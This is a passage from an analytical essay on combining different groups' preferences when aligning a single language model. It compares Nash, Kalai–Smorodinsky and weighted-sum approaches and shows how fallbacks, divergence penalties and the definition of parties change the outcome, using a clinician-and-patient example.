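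The Nash solution changes as well. If failing to agree is again as bad for each group as always getting the response it likes less, and carries no penalty, the Nash product is largest when the shared model gives x about 63% of the time. Multiplying group 2's rewards by 5.4 lowers this to about 55%. Multiplying group 2's β by 5.4 as well, to about 1.08, returns it to 63%. With a shared β of 0.2, group 2's noisy choices have the same effect as a strong wish to stay close to a reference model that mostly gives x.

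A shared β therefore equates the groups' units by assuming that one unit of divergence offsets the same amount of reward for each group. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable when we can interpret them as amounts of one common unit. Divergence could serve as that unit here, though both groups may be indifferent to it. Developers include the penalty to keep training from moving the model too far, partly because a reward model's predictions may fail for unfamiliar responses.

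There are two ways to keep the penalty without making this comparison. The developer can set the same limit on divergence for the shared model whatever the rewards, and apply the Nash solution to expected rewards within it. Changing a group's unit then leaves the set of permitted models as it was. Alternatively, the developer can subtract the penalty once, after combining the groups, and maximize

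ln(E[r₁] − d₁) + ln(E[r₂] − d₂) − βD(π).

Multiplying r₁ and d₁ by c adds the constant ln c to the objective, so the same model remains best. Here β determines how large a percentage gain in reward justifies a given divergence, and that percentage is the same for every group.

For a single reward function, a penalty and a limit are interchangeable, because every penalty weight β corresponds to some limit on divergence. Aouad and his co-authors likewise need to learn average utility only up to its unit in their main case, because adjusting β compensates for the unknown unit. This adjustment works for the groups' combined reward, but not for the separate rewards that go into it.

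### Replacing rewards with rankings of policies

Some researchers have looked for ways to combine people's preferences that don't use reward units at all. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, start from the familiar problem that the policy with the largest sum of rewards depends on everyone's units, which we can't learn by observing what people do. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.)

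They treat every policy as a point in a geometric space. A policy's score for each person is the fraction of the space's volume that the person ranks below it. One of their rules adds these scores across people. In our example, a policy is the probability p of giving x. Group 1 ranks it above a fraction p of all policies, and group 2 ranks it above a fraction 1 − p. The sum is always 1, so this rule scores all policies equally, as the relative utilitarian solution did in the example of the hiker and the collector.

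Changing a reward's unit or zero doesn't affect these fractions, but changing the list of responses does. Suppose y has ten versions and each group is indifferent among them. A rule that equalized the two groups' fractions would give x half the time if y had one version, but only 7% of the time if it had ten, even though neither group has anything new to gain. Equal-variance normalization had the same problem when we counted ten versions of agreement A.

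Alamdari and colleagues also list Nash welfare among the rules that fail their invariance requirement. This is correct when the rule uses raw rewards, but not when it uses gains over a fallback, which someone has to choose.

### Counting people's choices

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep disagreement instead of resolving it. The method trains a small set of reward functions, each with its own weight. For every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that favour one should match the share of annotators who prefer it. Only the order of the rewards matters, so their units have no effect. The developer can then train a model for each function and show users several responses, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

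Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, apply a similar idea to a single system. They want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. If 50.1% of people prefer one response and 49.9% the other, reinforcement learning without a penalty always gives the first. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of all comparisons. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution.) A proportional system would give each response about half of the time.

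The table applies these methods and the earlier ones to the 90% and 60% example, ignoring the penalty. Across the two groups combined, people choose x in 65% of comparisons.

| Method | What it treats as equal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding separately learned rewards | Equally consistent choices | x always |
| Pooling all choices | One choice by anybody | x always |
| Nash learning from human feedback | One choice by anybody | x always |
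| Pairwise calibration (Halpern and colleagues) | One choice by anybody | 65% of the weight on reward functions that favour x |
| Proportional alignment (Kim and colleagues) | One first choice by anybody | x 65% of the time |
| Adding standardized rewards | Each group's spread of rewards | A tie |
| Adding volumes of policies (Alamdari and colleagues) | Equal fractions of all policies | A tie |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions | Each group's largest possible gain, with only two responses | x half of the time |

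The methods that count choices avoid comparing how much people have at stake by giving every choice the same weight. Voting uses the same principle, which may be a good one when nobody can measure stakes reliably. However, counting choices this way also treats mistakes as disagreement. If everyone in group 2 actually prefers y but makes mistakes 40% of the time, an exactly proportional system should give x only 45% of the time.

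### Assuming a common scale

Other recent work, *Distortion of AI Alignment* by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), keeps average utility as the goal. They ask how far below the best possible average a method can fall when it learns only from comparisons. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the same number k determines how consistently each user's choices follow those utilities. When each user makes one comparison, every method has some population for which the best average is at least about k/2 times the average it achieves, or about 2.5 times when k = 5.

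Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit. Standard reinforcement learning can do much worse, especially when the model must stay near its reference version. So a method that uses only choice frequencies can have a guarantee about average utility, but on a common scale that Gölz and colleagues assume. If one group's choices are noisier than another's, there is no single k, and their guarantee doesn't apply as it stands. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) seeks the same kind of guarantee for each of several overlapping groups, which protects a group from a policy that does well only on average across the population. It still targets average utility within each group.

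Aouad and colleagues replace the usual training objective with one that records only which response a majority prefers. If people's utilities are symmetrically distributed around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. In tests with simulated users based on real people, their method did not match the population's average preference in 8% of cases, compared with 12% for standard training. The method would still choose the wrong option in their 70–30 example, where the distribution isn't symmetric.

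Another approach defines one scale for everyone from the start. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies which people a developer should ask when it can afford human labels for only some comparisons and has to use AI predictions for the rest. It defines a person's utility as the accuracy of that person's labels. Accuracy has a common unit, so we can add it across people or give priority to those whose preferences the data represent badly. But recording two people's preferences equally accurately can be much more important for one of them than for the other.

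*APPA* (2026) compares groups by their rewards during training and gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. Its fairness index is highest when all groups' rewards are equal, so a given reward has to mean the same thing in every group. Bradley–Terry rewards wouldn't meet this requirement, because we could add a constant to one group's scores and make that group appear better off.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, return to adding utilities. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to each person's own choices and maximize a weighted sum of the fitted utilities. The weights are explicit, but the units of each person's utility still depend on how consistently that person chooses. In data on kidney allocation and food donations, people mostly agree about the direction of their preferences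 but differ in strength. Some of this difference may only reflect how carefully they answered.

The method can also set a minimum for each person, and some of these minimums don't depend on units. For example, a developer can require that nobody be worse off than if the system answered at random, or that nobody lose more than 10% of the most they could gain over random answers. In data from 2,387 people who compared language model responses, maximizing the sum without a minimum left some people worse off than random answers would. The first minimum prevents this by comparing each person's result only with that person's own baseline, but somebody has to decide that random answers are the right baseline.

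## Choosing the fallback, the best case and the parties for a shared AI model

A developer can learn from preference data how each group ranks a model's responses. To apply a bargaining solution, the developer must also choose which groups to include, a fallback, and a best case for each group. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a bargaining problem as an optimization problem with several objectives and a reference point. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are then three ways of combining the objectives into one. A computer can combine the objectives, but somebody has to supply them and the reference point.

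Suppose a health service wants one model to answer medical questions from clinicians and patients. In the example with three agreements, let party 1 be the clinicians and party 2 the patients. Under A, the model gives technical answers. Under B, it answers in plain language, and under C, it gives a technical answer followed by a short explanation. As before, A is worth (10, 0), B is worth (0, 10) and C is worth (8, 6), and the health service can choose among them by lottery.

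### Three possible fallbacks

If the groups don't agree, the health service might deploy nothing, keep its current model or build a separate model for each group. Suppose the current model gives technical answers that are worth 3 to the clinicians, but patients can't follow them, so they are no better off than with no model. The clinicians have more money and data, so a model built only for them would be worth 7 to them. The patients' own model would be worth 2 to the patients.

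| Fallback | Utilities | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deployment | (0, 0) | (8, 6) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| Current model | (3, 0) | (8, 6) | (7.96, 6.02) |
| Separate models | (7, 2) | (8.17, 5.50) | (8.42, 4.74) |

Using the current model as the fallback changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The clinicians' gains are measured from 3, so their largest possible gain is 7. The patients' best case falls from 10 to 8.5, because a model that always wrote in plain language would leave the clinicians worse off than the current model does. Setting (u₁ − 3)/7 equal to u₂/8.5 gives (7.96, 6.02), where each group gets about 71% of its largest possible gain.

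The Nash solution stays at C. The clinicians' gain there falls from 8 to 5, so one unit for the patients now offsets 0.83 units for the clinicians instead of 1.33. C is a corner, so it remains the best agreement at any exchange rate between 1/3 and 2. The Nash solution would move towards A only if the current model were worth more than 6 to the clinicians.

If the fallback is no deployment, having no model counts as a common starting point for both groups, even if clinicians can ask a colleague and patients have nobody to ask. If the fallback is the current model, the common starting point is whatever each group gets from it today. If the fallback is separate models, it is what each group could obtain on its own, so the group with more money and data gets a larger share.

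If the fallback is the current model, the developer can calculate each group's gain from preference data alone. Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero, and because people compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own zero. Subtracting the current model's expected reward cancels these zeros. If the fallback is no deployment, the developer usually can't calculate the gains this way, because people compare responses with each other and not with having no model. The developer would have to ask them which responses are worse than none.

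But using the current model as the fallback takes as given any advantage it already gives some groups. If the health service trained that model on choices made mostly by clinicians, the patients' fallback of 0 reflects that earlier decision. With this fallback, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the patients 6.02, compared with 6.67 if the fallback were no deployment. The advantage can also persist, because if the health service deploys an efficient model and uses it as the next fallback, no group can gain without another losing until new options appear.

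Separate models could also be good enough that the groups shouldn't share one. If each group's own model were worth 7 to it, no shared model would be as good for both, since giving the clinicians 7 leaves at most 6.5 for the patients. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), which suggests using Nash or egalitarian welfare in reward modelling, lists the trade-off between general-purpose and specialized models as a critical issue. A developer who insisted on one model to save money would then be asking at least one group to accept a model worth less to it than its own.

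### How training methods choose a zero

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gave an early theoretical account of training one model with the Nash product of several parties' rewards. The method learns a reward function for each party, and it needs fewer comparisons from each because the reward functions use shared features. It then scores each candidate model by the lowest Nash product consistent with the data, which guards against errors in the learned rewards.

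The paper motivates separate reward functions with an example in which half the population values three options at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. If everyone always chooses the option they prefer, all the pooled comparisons are ties, and a model that picks at random averages 0.63, while the compromise (the middle option) would give everyone 0.9. But this example overstates the problem with pooling. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the paper assumes later, people would choose the compromise over either extreme in about 59% of pooled comparisons, so a pooled reward model would find it too.

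For each prompt, Zhong and colleagues set a party's zero at the reward of the response it likes least. This is easy to compute, and it makes the Nash product independent of the units and zeros of the learned rewards. However, a response that the model would never give can then affect the outcome. Suppose one such response is a confident but false technical answer, worth −20 to the clinicians and 0 to the patients, who can't follow it. The clinicians' zero falls from 0 to −20. The product is now 28 × 6 = 168 at C and 20 × 10 = 200 at B, so the method selects B. The clinicians' strong dislike of the false answer therefore reduces their reward from 8 to 0. The paper mentions the reward under a reference policy as an alternative zero, which would avoid this problem.

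*Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a later version of the paper, instead adds one constant, C₀, to every party's rewards to keep them positive. It acknowledges that different constants can lead to different models, although C₀ has no effect on the preference data. Using the same constant for everyone also makes the units matter again. With C₀ = 200, the products at A, C and B are 42,000, 42,848 and 42,000, so C is best. Multiplying the patients' rewards by 10 changes the products to 42,000, 54,080 and 60,000, so B is best. When the constant is large compared with the rewards, maximizing the product is almost the same as maximizing the sum.

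The later version also reports a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. The method came closer to the largest Nash product than two pooled reward models did, and the pooled models remained substantially below it as the data grew. Because the researchers constructed the true rewards themselves, the simulation tests how well the method learns those rewards, but it can't show whether C₀ is the right zero.

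Other researchers apply the Nash solution to each small step of training. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains the idea, which it credits to Navon and co-authors. The fallback is to leave the model's parameters as they are, and the feasible set contains all changes up to a fixed size. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a version for language models in which the parties are training objectives:

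1. Calculate each objective's gradient, the direction of change that improves it fastest.
2. Find weights such that each objective's weight, multiplied by its gain from the combined step, is approximately 1.
3. Change the model in the direction of the weighted sum of the gradients.

Each weight is 1 divided by the objective's gain, like the weights of 1/8 and 1/6 that Shapley's method assigned at C. Doubling an objective's rewards halves its weight and leaves the step unchanged. But the algorithm also keeps the weights within fixed limits for numerical stability, so an objective whose rewards are very small numbers could reach the upper limit and lose influence. It also uses the same penalties for every objective, which can make the units matter again, as the shared β did. The fallback moves with the model, so many small bargains may not lead to the Nash solution measured from the original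 model, as happened when the parties bargained in two rounds.

In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), the objectives first compete until they reach an equilibrium, and their losses there become the fallback. An objective that does well in the competition therefore gets a better fallback. *TriAlign* (2026) multiplies the rewards of different social groups after adding a small constant ε to each, again for numerical stability. This sets every group's fallback at a reward of −ε, regardless of what that reward is worth to the group.

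*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses training instead of such a formula. Two copies of a model negotiate while playing characters with conflicting aims, a judge decides whether they have reached a concrete solution, and training rewards the negotiations that succeed. This avoids an explicit zero point, but the comparison between the characters then depends on what the copies propose and what the training rewards, and these are harder to check than a number in a formula.

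The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the work of Zhong and colleagues and observes that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the chosen welfare function. The choice of zero can matter just as much, as in the example of the false technical answer, where the formula was the same at C and B.

### Each group's best model

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also requires the best model for each group, which depends on what training can achieve. With the usual penalty for divergence, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the model that is best for a reward function r. In the notation used earlier, its probability of giving response y is proportional to

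π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving y. If that probability is zero, it stays zero however much the group wants the response.

Rare responses are also at a disadvantage. Suppose β is 0.2 and a group has one favourite response and values all the others equally. If the reference model gives the favourite 20% of the time, members have to prefer it to the others in 57% of comparisons for the group's best model to give it half of the time. If the reference model gives it once in a million answers, they have to prefer it in 94% of comparisons. A group that the reference model already serves well therefore has a better best case.

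A limit on divergence has a similar effect. Suppose the reference model gives technical answers 80% of the time and plain ones the other 20%, and failing to agree is as bad for each group as always getting the style it likes less. The table shows how often the shared model should give technical answers under different limits.

| Limit on divergence | Technical answers permitted | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
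| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0–100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.223 | 50–100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.105 | 60–96% | 60% | 71% |

With a limit of 0.223, an even split is still possible, and the Nash solution selects it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 67% technical answers because the patients can now get plain answers at most half of the time, while the clinicians can get technical answers every time. The developer may have set the limit to keep training stable, but the limit also makes each plain answer count for more in the patients' share.

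Rules about permitted behaviour also change the best case. Suppose the health service forbids B because answers without the technical part leave out important warnings. The patients' best case is now 6, at C. The Nash solution stays at C, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (8.33, 5), which is worse for the patients than both C and the lottery they had before. If the health service still measured the patients' gains against 10, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would be C. Some forbidden outcomes clearly shouldn't count towards a group's best case, such as getting help with a crime, but it is less clear that patients should get a smaller share because of a rule meant to protect them.

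The mix of prompts after deployment also matters, because it determines which effects on people are achievable in the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use. A group whose concerns rarely come up therefore has little to gain even from its ideal AI model, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would treat that small gain as equal to another group's large one.

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) defend this treatment for groups that share a prediction model. Their fallback is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and each group's best case is the most accurate predictor for it within a permitted class. In one example, they predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. Predictions for the non-white group can improve about ten times as much as those for the white group. A method that minimizes the largest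 shortfall from any group's best predictor achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but makes predictions for white workers worse than the baseline by 74% of their possible improvement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution achieves 57% of the possible improvement for each group.

Han and colleagues object that the first method treats a unit of prediction error as equally important in both groups, but their own method treats each group's whole possible improvement as equally important. If we set the white group's possible improvement to 1 and the non-white group's to 10, white workers gain about 1.3 from moving to equal percentages and non-white workers lose 2.5. If errors do the same harm in both groups, the loss outweighs the gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does guarantee that nobody does worse than the baseline, but a developer could require that separately, without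 equalizing percentages.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) describes a compromise between a language model's objectives by where it falls between the lowest and highest reward for each objective. This is again a zero–one scale, and it too depends on which responses set the lowest and highest rewards.

### Who counts as a party

Suppose the health service counts patients and the relatives who care for them as two groups, although their preferences are identical. The Nash solution now maximizes u₁u₂² instead of u₁u₂. On the line from C to B, this is u₁(10 − u₁/2)², which is largest at u₁ = 6.67. The outcome moves from (8, 6) to (6.67, 6.67), so the clinicians lose 1.33 even though nobody's preferences or options have changed.

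Counting doctors and nurses separately, however, would leave the Nash solution at C. It would move towards A only if the clinicians counted as at least five groups. Scale invariance prevents a group from gaining influence by multiplying its utilities, but not by registering several times.

The developer can prevent this by weighting groups by their number of members, so that dividing a group also divides its weight. The rule then counts people instead of groups, so small minorities have little influence. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't change when the patients count twice, since both copies receive the same fraction. But it gives a group of ten people the same fraction as a group of ten million, so any small group with distinctive preferences can have a large effect once it is included.

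Splitting a group can also work against most of its members. Suppose the model can only give technical or plain answers, and 40% of patients prefer technical ones. If these patients become a separate party, two of the three parties want technical answers, and the Nash solution raises the share of technical answers from one half to two thirds.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* gives every party equal weight and calls this "a modeling and normative choice". A party can be one person or a group, so the choice includes who counts as a party as well as how much weight each one gets. Kim and colleagues point out that welfare-function methods usually assume that the developer knows each person's group. Their own method groups people by first choice and estimates the groups' sizes from comparisons. Different populations can produce the same comparisons, so the method can't always determine the sizes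 exactly. But it limits how much a group can increase the probability of its first choice by misreporting, and the limit depends on the group's share of the population.

Some groups may be missing from the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, when annotators disagree, many developers keep only the majority's answer for training. If patients are a minority of annotators and lose every vote, nobody can use the resulting data to include them as a party later.

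### Stating the comparison openly

Instead of leaving the comparison to these choices, the health service could state how much a gain for patients counts relative to a gain for clinicians. Suppose it measures the patients' gains by the number of dangerous misunderstandings avoided and the clinicians' gains by the time saved. It can then maximize u₁ + wu₂, where w is the weight of one unit for patients. A is best if w is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 2, and B if it is above 2. So the health service can choose C without a precise figure for w if it has enough evidence to rule out a weight below 1/3 or above 2.

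Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a theorem of Harsanyi's that provides some justification for weighted sums. If a social preference satisfies the axioms of expected utility and ranks two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, then a weighted sum of people's utilities represents it. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Ding and colleagues' method lets a developer state such priorities when deciding whose preferences to ask about. It favours people whose preferences the training data represent badly, and it can also give extra weight to a group the developer names. These priorities can conflict. Ding and colleagues prove that if the priority for badly represented people is strong enough, and only one plan is best for the worst-represented person, that plan comes out best whether or not the named group gets extra weight. So a developer who announces both priorities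 also has to say how strong each one is.

In their experiments, the named group was a random 10% of the simulated users. A random group is enough to test whether the weights direct human labels to the intended people, but not to show that a real group should have more weight. Their example of a priority is an educational assistant that favours students who prefer guided questions to brief answers. That priority is based on the product's purpose, but a company could just as easily use such weights to favour its best customers.

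Minimum standards are another way to state a comparison. *Projection Optimization* (2025) gives each group its own way of combining objectives and its own target for the combined score. Wojtowicz and colleagues include minimums for each person, limits on harm to groups, and rules that balance a person's loss against the public's gain. For example, the health service might require that patients correctly understand the dose in at least 99% of answers about medicines. It would have to defend the 99%, but patients and clinicians could both understand the standard.

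The drawbacks of this approach are that someone gets the power to decide whose gains count for more, and that the evidence may be poor. Hospitals may record clinicians' time carefully but never hear about a patient who misunderstood an answer at home. Groups may also exaggerate their needs, and checking their claims may require private medical information. The health service could ask a panel of clinicians and patients to set the weights, but it would first have to decide how many of each to appoint, which raises the problem of listing the parties again.

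I think explicit comparisons of people's utilities are most useful where the possible harm is serious and measurable. A scale-invariant solution is easier to defend for differences of style, where the groups have little at stake and their claims about how strongly they care are hard to check. The health service could therefore set its standard for answers about doses first and let the groups bargain over the rest. That standard would rule out some models, so the health service would still have to decide whether to measure each group's best case before or after applying it.
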